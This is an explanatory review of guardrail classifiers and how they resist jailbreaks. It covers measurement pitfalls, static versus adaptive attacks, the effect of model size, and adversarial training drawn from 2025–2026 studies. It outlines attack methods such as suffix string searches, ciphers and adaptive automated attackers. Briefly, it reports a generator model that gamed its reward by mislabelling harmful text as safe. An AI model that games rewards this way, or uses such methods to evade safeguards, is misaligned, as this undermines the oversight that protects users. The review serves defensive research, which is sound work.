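# Small guardrail models against more capable attackers

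## What a guardrail model does and how its resistance is measured

A guardrail model, or guard, is a language model, or sometimes part of one, used only to judge whether an input or output breaks a set of rules. It works beside a larger system, the guarded model, which answers the user. If someone asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon, the guarded model may well refuse by itself, because its developer trained it to. The guard is a second check, which the developer can update without retraining the chatbot. Guards are usually much smaller than the models they protect, and many attackers now use language models far more capable than the guard.

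A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. Many jailbreaks work on only one question, but a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most forbidden questions in a field. Universal jailbreaks worry developers more because, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), making a dangerous substance takes many steps, and a novice, who cannot check the science, needs reliable and detailed answers about nearly all of them.

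### Where a guard sits and why it is small

A guard can be placed before the guarded model, after it, or in both places. *HaloGuard 1.0* (Astroware AI, 2026) describes two input guards, which classify each request before the larger model receives it. An input guard can stop a bad request early, but it can't check the answer, as an output guard can. Chatbots display text while they are still producing it, so an output guard that waited for the full answer would act after the user had already seen it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers include both kinds of guard, and the output guard computes a new score at every token (a word or a piece of one) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a limit.

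Two separate guards can miss a harmful answer written in code words, because the guard that checks the answer never receives the request explaining the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a guard that reads the request and answer together. It used about 50% more compute than the pair.

A guard's computing needs matter because it runs on every request, nearly all of them harmless, and any delay affects every user. The guards that Sharma and colleagues proposed for practical use added 23.7% to the guarded model's computation, even after a switch to a smaller base model. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the added computation with a cascade, in which a guard that needs very little computation screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a guard that needs more. Their least compute-intensive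 first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word) instead of its text. By their estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. In a month's trial on live traffic, the probe sent roughly 5.5% of exchanges to the second guard, and the cascade added only 3.5% as much computation as the older pair of guards had.

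### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A guard outputs a score, often treated as the probability that the request or exchange is harmful. The operator sets a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. Some harmless requests will also score above the threshold, and the share that do is the false-positive rate.

If a guard with a false-positive rate of 0.1% receives 1,000,000 harmless requests and 100 attacks, and catches 95 of the attacks, it also flags 1,000 harmless requests. Only 95 of its 1,095 flags, or 8.7%, are attacks. This share is low, even though the guard is right about 99.9% of the harmless requests and 95% of the attacks, because harmless requests outnumber attacks by ten thousand to one.

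To catch the other five attacks, the operator has to lower the threshold. These attacks have the lowest scores, meaning they look most like ordinary traffic, so the new threshold falls in a range where many ordinary requests also score. If the false-positive rate rises to 1% (a figure chosen for illustration), the guard flags all 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless requests. Catching the five extra attacks adds 9,000 false alarms, or 1,800 per attack, and fewer than 1% of flagged requests are now attacks.

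Operators therefore tend to decide first how many false alarms they can tolerate, then accept whatever detection rate that leaves. Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that their main guards flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The finished system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Sharma and colleagues report that an early prototype that put robustness first refused about 44% of traffic.

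Open guards, whose weights anyone can download, differ widely in how they balance detection against false alarms, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B let through 97.3% of harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of harmful ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B let through 91.2% and caught 82.0%. The smaller of the two guards in *HaloGuard 1.0* wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. On the million requests above, 4.3% would mean 43,000 false alarms, though the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower because benchmarks include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

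### Who the attackers are

Most ordinary users who run into a guard rephrase once or twice and give up, but skilled people keep trying. Developers hire some of them for red teaming, an authorised attempt to break a system to find its weaknesses. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) recruited 127 remote workers for OpenAI and offered bounties, usually $510 per target, split among those who succeeded.

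In automated search, a program generates large numbers of variants and keeps the ones that work best, without needing human insight. The last kind of attacker is another language model, which can read a refusal, guess what triggered it and write something new. Its own safety training may lead it to refuse to attack, so Guo and colleagues used a version of GPT-5 from which they had removed the safeguards. The categories overlap in practice, and some of the human red teamers in the trials by Sharma and colleagues used language models to help them.

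### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attacked items, that get past the defence within a stated number of attempts. Reports often omit the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the published figure is normally a share of goals, not of attacks. If a tester tries a forbidden question fifty times and gets one harmful answer, that question counts as a full success.

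If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% after 90 attempts, although the attack has not improved. The same effect appears in data from the red teamers whom Guo and colleagues hired. Against a model with an output monitor, they succeeded on 7.1% of tasks but only 0.2% of attempts, because they made about 43 attempts per task.

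Comparing the success rates of two attacks is misleading when they get different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined an earlier study in which a new attack scored 89% and an established one 31%. The new attack had 392 responses per question to choose from, while the established one had only one. They also asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 160 questions with no jailbreak, fifty times each at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the questions, at least one response counted as a success.

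Measuring an attack's success rate also requires a judge, usually a program, to decide which attempts succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model graded whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers checked the 50 selected replies from one of the three target models by hand and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful information.

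Even a fairly accurate judge can make two equally vulnerable systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which exactly half of attacks succeed against each system and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on one system and to miss real successes on the other.

### Static tests, adaptive tests and ordinary accuracy

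A static test replays a fixed set of attacks, while an adaptive test lets the attacker see the results and adjust. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice between them can completely change the verdict on a guard. The study placed Llama Guard 3 in front of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and used harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark.

| Test | Success without guard | Success with guard |
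|---|---|---|
| Static, direct requests | 25.9% | 2.8% |
| Static, attacks written in advance | 25.6% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| Adaptive, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% |

AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming are automated attackers that revise their prompts after each reply. The guard appears very effective against static attacks but had almost no effect against AutoDAN-Turbo. The same two attackers had lower success rates against two other models even without the guard, and adding it reduced those rates by at most 13 percentage points.

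The adaptive attacks in the table were also much stronger against the unguarded model, so some of the difference may come from better attacks and more attempts rather than adaptation to the guard. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested the effect of adaptation separately, though its defenders were general-purpose models working on tasks, not guards. Frontier models attacked one another for up to 15 rounds. The success rate was 0–1% counting only the first round, and 7.9% to 16.8% over all the rounds, depending on the defender. On three of the scenarios, the researchers then kept the limit at 15 attempts and varied only the attacker's memory. The attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and none when it could not. The sample is small, but repeated attempts alone cannot explain this difference.

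The gap also appears with defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the most successful static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time, when tested on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The gap was narrower on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, at 11.5 percentage points.

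Developers can try to close the gap with adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks made against it, usually in repeated rounds. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way, using an attacker that kept writing new attacks against the current version. The trained model then resisted every attack in an internal test that used a fixed set of prompt injection attacks. On a different set of tasks, human red teamers who could adapt their attacks still beat it 11.7% of the time, down from 36.2% before the training.

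Guard developers most often publish a different measure, accuracy on ordinary harmful prompts. It shows whether a guard recognises a harmful request from someone who has made no special effort to disguise it. Young tested ten open guards on a mixture of public benchmark prompts and 145 prompts written for the study, many of them framed as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard on the public prompts, was right on 91.0% of those and 33.8% of the new ones. The new set is small, and Young may have leaned towards framings he expected to work. Still, the guard made these errors in a static test, with a single try per prompt and no attacker adjusting the prompts to get past it.

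A clean score can also mislead when the harm is rare. A guard that fails once in 1,000 attacks has about a 90% chance of passing a 100-attack test without a miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the limit on what a test of a given size can show and checks eight collections of tests against it. The collections are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

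### Parameter count, general ability and skill at guarding

People who call a guard small or weak may mean any of three things. The first is its parameter count, the number of values learned in training, which largely determines how much compute the guard needs to run. The second is its general ability, as measured by an exam such as MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. The third is its skill at guarding, measured by how many attacks it catches at a given false-positive rate.

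A small guard can sort harmful prompts from harmless ones better than much larger guards. The smaller guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* has 0.8 billion parameters, yet its average F1 score across seven benchmarks was higher than that of rival guards with up to 27 billion. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught.) Much of the development effort went into the training data, which pairs harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic and in similar vocabulary. The benchmarks are static, so the result doesn't show how well the guard would resist a determined attacker.

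Researchers compare attacker and defender by their capability gap, which is the attacker's general ability minus the defender's, measured on the same test. Subtracting raw percentages would distort the gap, because going from 89% to 99% removes nearly all of a model's errors, while going from 50% to 60% removes only a fifth of them. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) therefore first converts each score p into a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With natural logarithms, 10% becomes −2.2, 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. If an attacker scores 85% and a defender scores 40%, their logits are about 1.73 and −0.41, and the gap is 2.14.

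The same research shows that MMLU-Pro scores can be a poor guide to resistance. Of 29 models, the four earliest Llama models, all general-purpose, resisted stronger attackers far better than their scores predicted. There is even less reason to expect an exam in subjects like physics and law to predict how well a guard model resists attack, because a guard is specially trained for a single task.

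## Whether a larger guard is harder to fool

In some experiments, a larger guard is harder to fool, as one might expect given that language models usually get better at reading and reasoning as their parameter count grows. In others, a model ten times larger gains almost nothing or does worse than the smaller one. Size seems to help most when the developer has trained the guard on attacks, but few comparisons change only the guard's size.

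### Classifiers that had never seen an attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested the widest range of sizes. They used ten models from the open Pythia family, which have a consistent design and the same training text, and several from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They turned each model into a classifier by replacing the layer that predicts words with one that chooses between two labels. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. For each task, they then trained every model on 20,000 examples, none of which contained an attack.

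Two of the six tasks were ordinary ones, telling spam from normal email and positive film reviews from negative ones. Two used people's judgements of which chatbot answers were more helpful or more harmless. The last two were artificial, deciding whether two strings matched and whether the first word of a prompt was longer than the second. None of these tasks is guarding in the strict sense, but a guard is also a classifier, and with only two labels it is clear whether an attack worked.

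The main attack used the model's internal calculations to search for a short string of tokens that would flip the label when added to the end of a text. It ran a new search for each text and each model, which makes the test adaptive. Howe and colleagues counted only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Otherwise a small model's ordinary mistakes would have looked like successful attacks.

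The results for Pythia depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Lowest accuracy without attack, smallest model | Lowest accuracy without attack, largest model | Attack success as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.1% | 95.5% | Fell from almost 100% to under 20% |
| Spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | Rose between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Word length | 87.6% | 96.0% | No improvement |

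On film reviews, size made an enormous difference. On spam, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters was easier to fool. The word-length task is perhaps the most instructive, because the largest model made about a third as many ordinary errors as the smallest and was still no harder to attack. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a clear improvement there. (The strength of the attack varied from task to task, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%, so the table can't show which task is easiest to attack.)

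Size mattered less for Qwen2.5. Larger models seemed somewhat more resistant on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and helpfulness showed no obvious trend. Howe and colleagues think the narrower range of sizes partly explains this. They also suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger models, reduced the differences between sizes.

Howe and colleagues did find a steady improvement in one other test, which used the chat versions of Qwen2.5. The attacker tried to get answers to harmful questions that the model had previously refused, and resistance rose with each increase in model size. Unlike the classifiers, these models had been through safety training. The researchers believe this explains the difference, since larger models learn more from each training example.

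### A middle-sized model that resisted best

Reward models are also closely related to guards, because they too reduce a text to a single number. They score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to produce better ones. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as the researchers knew, none of the three had any adversarial training.

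In most of the attacks, a program edited a bad answer step by step until it scored higher than a good one. The program generally needed more edits or succeeded less often against the 3-billion-parameter model than against the other two. Another attack, which tried to raise a good answer's score by inserting an unrelated sentence, succeeded more often against larger models. The comparison is imperfect because the 8-billion-parameter model was built on an older release of Llama than the other two, but the results don't suggest that the largest model is the safest choice.

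The attacker's budget can also distort a comparison between sizes. Tamber and colleagues let their program try 256 candidate edits at each of up to 512 steps. Against a 3-billion-parameter reward model they had trained without any defence, the attacks eventually succeeded 93% to 99% of the time. When nearly every attack succeeds, the success rate barely distinguishes between models, and the number of edits is more informative. A small budget can instead make a model look more robust than it is. In a separate test on a search model, they found that a weaker attacker made adversarial training look far more effective than it was.

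### Open guards of two sizes

Young's comparison of ten open guards on 1,445 prompts included two pairs made up of a small and a large version from the same company. In both pairs, the small version had higher overall accuracy.

| Guard | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts let through | Accuracy on the 145 unpublished prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% | 27.6% |
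| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% | 29.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 51.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% | 24.8% |

Young describes this as inverse scaling, meaning that performance falls as size rises. The Llama Guard result is weak evidence for it. The 1B version caught 35.8 percentage points more of the harmful prompts, but it also wrongly flagged 33.2 points more of the harmless ones, so it may simply flag prompts more readily. That tendency can raise overall accuracy on this test, because 935 of the 1,445 prompts were harmful. Flagging every prompt would have scored 64.7%, which is better than seven of the ten guards.

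The ShieldGemma results are better evidence, because the 2B version caught 12.7 points more of the harmful prompts than the 9B version and let through only 1.6 points fewer of the harmless ones. However, the 2B version's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Young tried seven templates, and accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a far wider spread than the 2B version's 7.7-point lead over the 9B. He did not repeat this check on the 9B version, so a different template might have changed which version scored higher.

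All the guards did worse on Young's unpublished prompts, with losses ranging from 6.5 percentage points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B to 57.2 points for Qwen3Guard-8B. Young suggests that larger guards may have more room to memorise the patterns of public benchmarks, which would leave them less prepared for anything new. Only one of the two pairs fits this suggestion. Llama Guard 3 8B lost much more than the 1B version (26.2 points against 9.9), but ShieldGemma-9B lost less than the 2B version (27.8 against 38.6). The larger ShieldGemma also did better on the unpublished prompts, though only by about three prompts out of 145.

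A small loss is also less impressive than it sounds, because 135 of the 145 prompts were harmful, which gives a guard that flags freely an even bigger advantage than it has on the full set. The two guards with the smallest losses, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Llama Guard 3 1B, also let through the fewest harmless prompts, about 65% each. In 11.1% of its responses, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict.

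### Small guards with better training

Training can matter much more than size, at least for ordinary accuracy. Guards trained on single prompts often fail when the same harm appears in a long conversation or in the log of an AI agent using tools. To address this, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, rewrote 1,000 safety cases from public datasets in several such formats and trained guards to give the same verdict on a case whatever its format.

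They applied this method to three versions of Qwen3Guard and tested them on agent logs and on rules the guards had not seen in training. The table gives the guards' F1 scores.

| Size | Agent logs (ATBench) | Unfamiliar rules (PolicyGuardBench) | Unfamiliar rules (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| 4 billion | 67.1 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
| 8 billion | 66.8 | 65.8 | 75.0 |

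The training raised the smallest guard's average by 45.1 points, while going from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the average by about half a point. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard led the 0.6-billion one by almost 14 points on DynaBench, but afterwards it had no lead. Pham and colleagues conclude that the structure of the training data matters more than model size for this kind of generalisation. Their results support that, but they did not test the guards against attackers trying to fool them.

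An even smaller guard comes close to the best large ones on standard benchmarks. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard with 0.3 billion parameters. Most guards are adapted chatbots that write out their verdict word by word, but GLiGuard reads the whole text together with a list of possible labels and scores all the labels at once, which makes it fast. On short texts it took 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B. Its average F1 was 87.7 on prompts, against 89.4 for the best of six larger guards, and 82.7 on responses, against 84.1 for the best. ShieldGemma-27B, the largest guard in the comparison, had the lowest average on both.

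These guards differ in design and training as well as size, so their ranking is weak evidence about the effect of size. The most useful comparison is with WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard, because GLiGuard was trained on the same data, with some extra labels from GPT-4.1. GLiGuard is less than a twentieth of WildGuard's size, but its average score was only 0.3 points lower on prompts and was 0.3 points higher on responses.

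The averages hide a difference on XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless requests that sound dangerous, where WildGuard scored 94.7 and GLiGuard only 74.3. Zaratiana and colleagues observed that the part of GLiGuard that sorts harms into categories sometimes reacts to surface cues in such cases. They list trigger words used harmlessly and harmful requests framed as role-play among the problems still to be fixed. A guard that relies on surface cues may do well on a fixed benchmark and still be easy for an attacker to get around by rewording a request.

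### Anthropic's five sizes

The clearest evidence in favour of larger guards comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same settings and amount of training data. They compared how many attacks each one caught at a fixed limit on false positives, so a larger guard couldn't do better just by flagging more, as may have happened with Llama Guard 3 1B.

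Resistance rose consistently with size. The researchers also held out 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used methods missing from the training data, some of them entirely new. Each attempt disguised one of ten questions about chemical weapons. Performance dropped less for larger input guards when they moved from familiar methods to these unfamiliar ones.

The output guards did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues offer two reasons. The methods were new to the input guard, but the answers they produced were not necessarily unlike those in the output guard's training data. Many of the unfamiliar jailbreaks also seemed to make the guarded model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious. The finding about unfamiliar attacks therefore applies only to input guards.

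More training data also substantially improved guards built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and disguising the training examples in more ways generally improved them further. Better methods could more than make up for a smaller model. Anthropic's prototype, which used guards built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reduced the attack success rate from about 14% to 0.5% on a sample of prompts from human red teamers. A later version built on Haiku did better still, while refusing far less ordinary traffic. However, the red teamers had written those prompts against the prototype, so the later version did not face attackers who were adapting to it.

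### Why the results disagree

An experiment isolates size only if the researchers change nothing else. Several of these comparisons don't meet that standard.

| Comparison | Sizes | Same training at every size? | Did the attacker adapt? | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues, Pythia | Ten | Yes | Yes | Varies by task |
| Sharma and colleagues | Five | Yes | No | Larger guards caught more attacks |
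| Pham and colleagues | Three | Same method and data | No | Almost none |
| Tamber and colleagues | Three | Different Llama releases | Yes | Middle size generally best |
| Young | Two pairs | Not established | No | Smaller versions more accurate overall |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | 0.3 billion against 7 to 27 billion | No | No | Small guard close to the best |

The experiments with Pythia, Claude and UniGuard isolate size best, and those with reward models come close. The open guards in Young's test and in the GLiGuard comparison are finished products whose developers may have changed the data, design or threshold along with the size. Excluding these products removes most of the evidence that smaller guards are better. But the three best-controlled experiments still gave three different results, so differences in training between sizes can't fully explain the disagreement.

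Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Pham and colleagues measured how well a guard sorts safe material from unsafe. Their result suggests that a well-trained guard with 0.6 billion parameters already has most of the ability their benchmarks require. Because their tests involved no attacker, they can't show whether a larger guard would be harder to fool, and the word-length task gives reason not to assume that a more accurate guard is also more resistant.

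The attacks also tested different abilities. Anthropic's jailbreak attempts included ciphers, translations and rewordings, and a larger guard may catch more of them because it can read them. Small guards have particular trouble with other languages. Howe and colleagues instead added strings to emails and reviews, which left the original text intact and exploited some quirk in how the classifier responded to the extra tokens. Size plausibly helps more with understanding a disguised request than with removing such quirks, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

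Whether the attacker adapts probably matters too. Anthropic tested every size of guard against the same fixed set of attacks. The attacks on Pythia and the reward models were adapted to each model, and in those tests larger models were not reliably harder to fool.

Among the safety-trained Qwen2.5 chat models, the larger ones resisted better even though the attack adapted to each model. This counts against the view that larger guards look better only until someone attacks them properly, though the evidence is imperfect because Alibaba has not released the models' training data and may not have trained every size in the same way. A more likely explanation is that size helps a model make use of safety training. The Pythia classifiers had none, while Anthropic's guards learned from large numbers of synthetic jailbreaks. Adversarial training across sizes tests this idea more directly.

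No experiment in the table trained guards of several sizes on the same attacks, let an attacker adapt to each guard, and compared the guards at the same false-positive rate. Until an experiment does all three, Anthropic's result is good evidence that a larger guard catches more of a known range of attacks, but weaker evidence that it is harder for a determined attacker to fool.

Several of these comparisons also include too few sizes to reveal a trend. If Howe and colleagues had tested only the 124-million and 6.7-billion-parameter classifiers, they would have concluded from spam that larger models are easier to fool, and probably the opposite from film reviews. Young's pairs also have only two sizes each, and the difference between them is much smaller.

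Comparing models from different developers adds data points, but the models then differ in more than size. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested seven chat models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to resist attacks better, but the rank correlation between size and attack success (−0.64) was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). They conclude that size does not predict robustness. That is too strong, because with seven models a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the data can't rule out a fairly strong effect of size.

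The choice of judge also affected this comparison. When a language model graded the answers, the larger model appeared clearly harder to fool, with attacks succeeding 30.8% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and 18.4% against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When a simple program looked for refusal phrases, the rates were similar, at 39.6% and 40.8%, but the program had missed at least 49 of the larger model's refusals because they contained curly apostrophes.

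## What adversarial training and attacker effort buy at each size

Howe and colleagues then trained their classifiers on attacks, which tests more directly whether size helps a model learn from safety training. They covered the same range of Pythia sizes as before, but stopped at 7 billion parameters for Qwen2.5. They also measured how much computation the attacker and defender each used, since an attacker who can use more usually succeeds more often.

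### The training loop

Training runs in rounds, and every round has the same four steps.

1. The researchers take 200 texts from the training set and attack the current version of the model with them, using the same string search as before.
2. They add the attacked texts to a pool, with the correct labels, whether or not the attack worked.
3. They train the model on 1,000 texts, some from the pool and some from the original training set.
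4. They save a copy of the model for testing, then attack the updated model in the next round.

The number of attacked texts among the 1,000 rises from 200 in the first round to 800 in the fourth, and stays there. From the fifth round on, the pool holds more than 800, so the researchers sample from it, favouring recent attacks and those the model handles worst. The rest of the 1,000 texts are clean. Accuracy on clean texts usually held steady or improved during training.

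The attack also grew stronger during training, from 8 search steps to 64, because an attack of fixed strength soon almost never succeeded. Each round takes more computation for a larger model, so Howe and colleagues kept total computation similar by training the smallest model for 60 rounds, a model with 1 billion parameters for 8 and the largest model for 5. They then tested saved copies of the models against an attack of 128 steps, twice the maximum used in training.

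On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from more than 90% to less than 20%. Further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. The smallest classifier has about a fortieth of GLiGuard's parameters, so a very small model can learn to resist an attack it has trained on, at least when the task is as narrow as spotting spam.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of resistance, but they used more computation in total. If a developer pays skilled people to write the attacks, examples are expensive and a larger model needs fewer of them. If a program generates the attacks, computation is the main cost and a smaller model is cheaper to train.

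In at least one respect, size did not make adversarial training more effective, because small and large models improved at similar rates. Where large models started out harder to fool, they kept that lead but didn't extend it.

Such a loop is harder to run on a real guard. A spam email is still spam after a random-looking string is added, so its label stays correct, but an attacker testing a guard has to write whole requests, and someone has to know which of them are harmful. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) trained a guard with 300 million parameters for Apple, using a larger model to generate difficult examples. When they rewarded the larger model for examples that the guard got wrong, it began writing harmful text labeled "safe" and harmless text labeled "unsafe", so the guard's apparent errors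 on these examples were often correct classifications.

A simpler method worked better. The researchers trained the generator on examples that the guard found difficult, had it write 10,000 new ones and trained the guard on those. In static tests, the guard's F1 score rose from 83.9 to 87.4 on HarmBench and from 81.8 to 84.8 on WildGuard, but fell from 68.6 to 57.2 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold improved on ToxicChat, so the guard may have become better at ranking prompts while its threshold was poorly set.

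### Attacks the training did not include

Developers can't know in advance every method attackers will use, so Howe and colleagues tested their trained classifiers against attacks that differed to varying degrees from the one used in training.

Training against the main attack also protected models of every size against a weaker attack that builds its string one token at a time. This protection was proportional to the protection the model gained against the main attack, regardless of size.

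Training against a weak attack helped much less. When the training attack only added random tokens, the main attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models improved even less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models simply learned to treat strange endings as suspicious, while larger models needed more sophisticated examples to improve.

Size did matter when the attacker moved the string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through. On the spam task, large Pythia models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Task difficulty also mattered. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, withstood the moved string on spam but not on the much harder task of judging which of two answers was more harmless.

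When the string came at the beginning, no size of model reliably kept its protection, although the attack took so much compute that the researchers ran it only once per model. Moving gibberish from the end of an email to the start would hardly make the email harder for a person to recognise as spam. The classifiers had apparently learned something more specific than "ignore the gibberish", and greater size only partly corrected this.

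*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense". It also notes that developers have made their safeguards take much more work to get past, though skilled people and attack programs still consistently do so. On that view, the useful measure of a defence is how much more effort an attacker needs.

### The balance of effort

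For each size of model, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has used for adversarial training. With both axes logarithmic, the slope was below 1 at every size, which means that when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker needed less than double its own to keep the same success rate.

If the slope is s, the attacker's required spending is proportional to the defender's spending raised to the power s. For example, with an illustrative slope of 0.5, the attacker needs to spend only 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as much to match a doubling of the defender's spending, and ten times as much to match a hundredfold increase. The defender was at an even greater disadvantage when the attacker used a method missing from the adversarial training.

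The slope compares how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, so it does not show which side uses more overall. The attacker's compute in this experiment is for a single text, while the defender trains once and protects every text. If each email needs a separate search, attacking with a thousand emails takes a thousand times as much compute. A universal jailbreak would avoid much of this, because the attacker could find it once and reuse it.

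Howe and colleagues still think larger models could eventually favour the defender. On their chart, the lines for larger models lie higher and further to the left, so the attacker needs more compute relative to the defender. Switching to a larger model moves the defender to a better line, instead of further along the same one. If the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it.

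That is a forecast from models with at most 11.6 billion parameters. The predicted trend may help guards less than chatbots, because operators need guards to stay small and can't freely switch to larger, more robust models. Part of the extra computation an attacker needs comes from running the larger model during the search. When someone attacks a guard through a public chatbot, the operator does much of that computation.

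Computation is an imperfect measure of effort in other ways too. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which also counts arithmetic operations, points out that this count leaves out delays, memory limits and how easily an attacker can run many searches at once. Its success measure also treats all jailbreaks as equal, although some are worth far more effort to an attacker than others.

### How the cost of training grows with size

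Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the public data from these experiments to estimate how much more computation it takes to protect a larger model to the same standard. He registered his method before looking at the results, so he could not choose an analysis to suit them. He counted all the computation used in adversarial training, including the search for attacks, until the attack success rate fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next test. Accuracy on clean texts also had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value.

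On the spam task, Canale had two training runs for each of eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and all 16 runs reached the target. The computation needed grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, or between 2.6 and 6 times as much computation for a model ten times larger.

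The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42, so a model ten times larger needed about 38% as many. Each example takes roughly ten times as much computation to process, so total computation should rise by a factor of 10 × 0.38 = 3.8, close to the fourfold increase observed. The computation for Pythia's original training grows in direct proportion to model size, so adversarial training fell from about 0.3% of that computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

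The exponents for the other tasks were lower.

| Task | Exponent | 95% interval | Cost for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| Matching strings | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

These figures may understate the training compute needed to protect larger models. The smaller models trained for more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably raised their compute use and lowered the exponent. The four smallest models all followed the same procedure and had an exponent of 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be conclusive. The training and test attacks also came from the same family, and the data cover only models up to 2.6 billion parameters, a range that includes the smallest guards in the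 previous section but not those with 7 or 8 billion.

Canale also found that no model trained only on random strings, at any size, got the main attack's success rate down to 10%. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Within the range of training that Howe and colleagues tried, extra rounds on random strings did not make up for leaving out the main attack.

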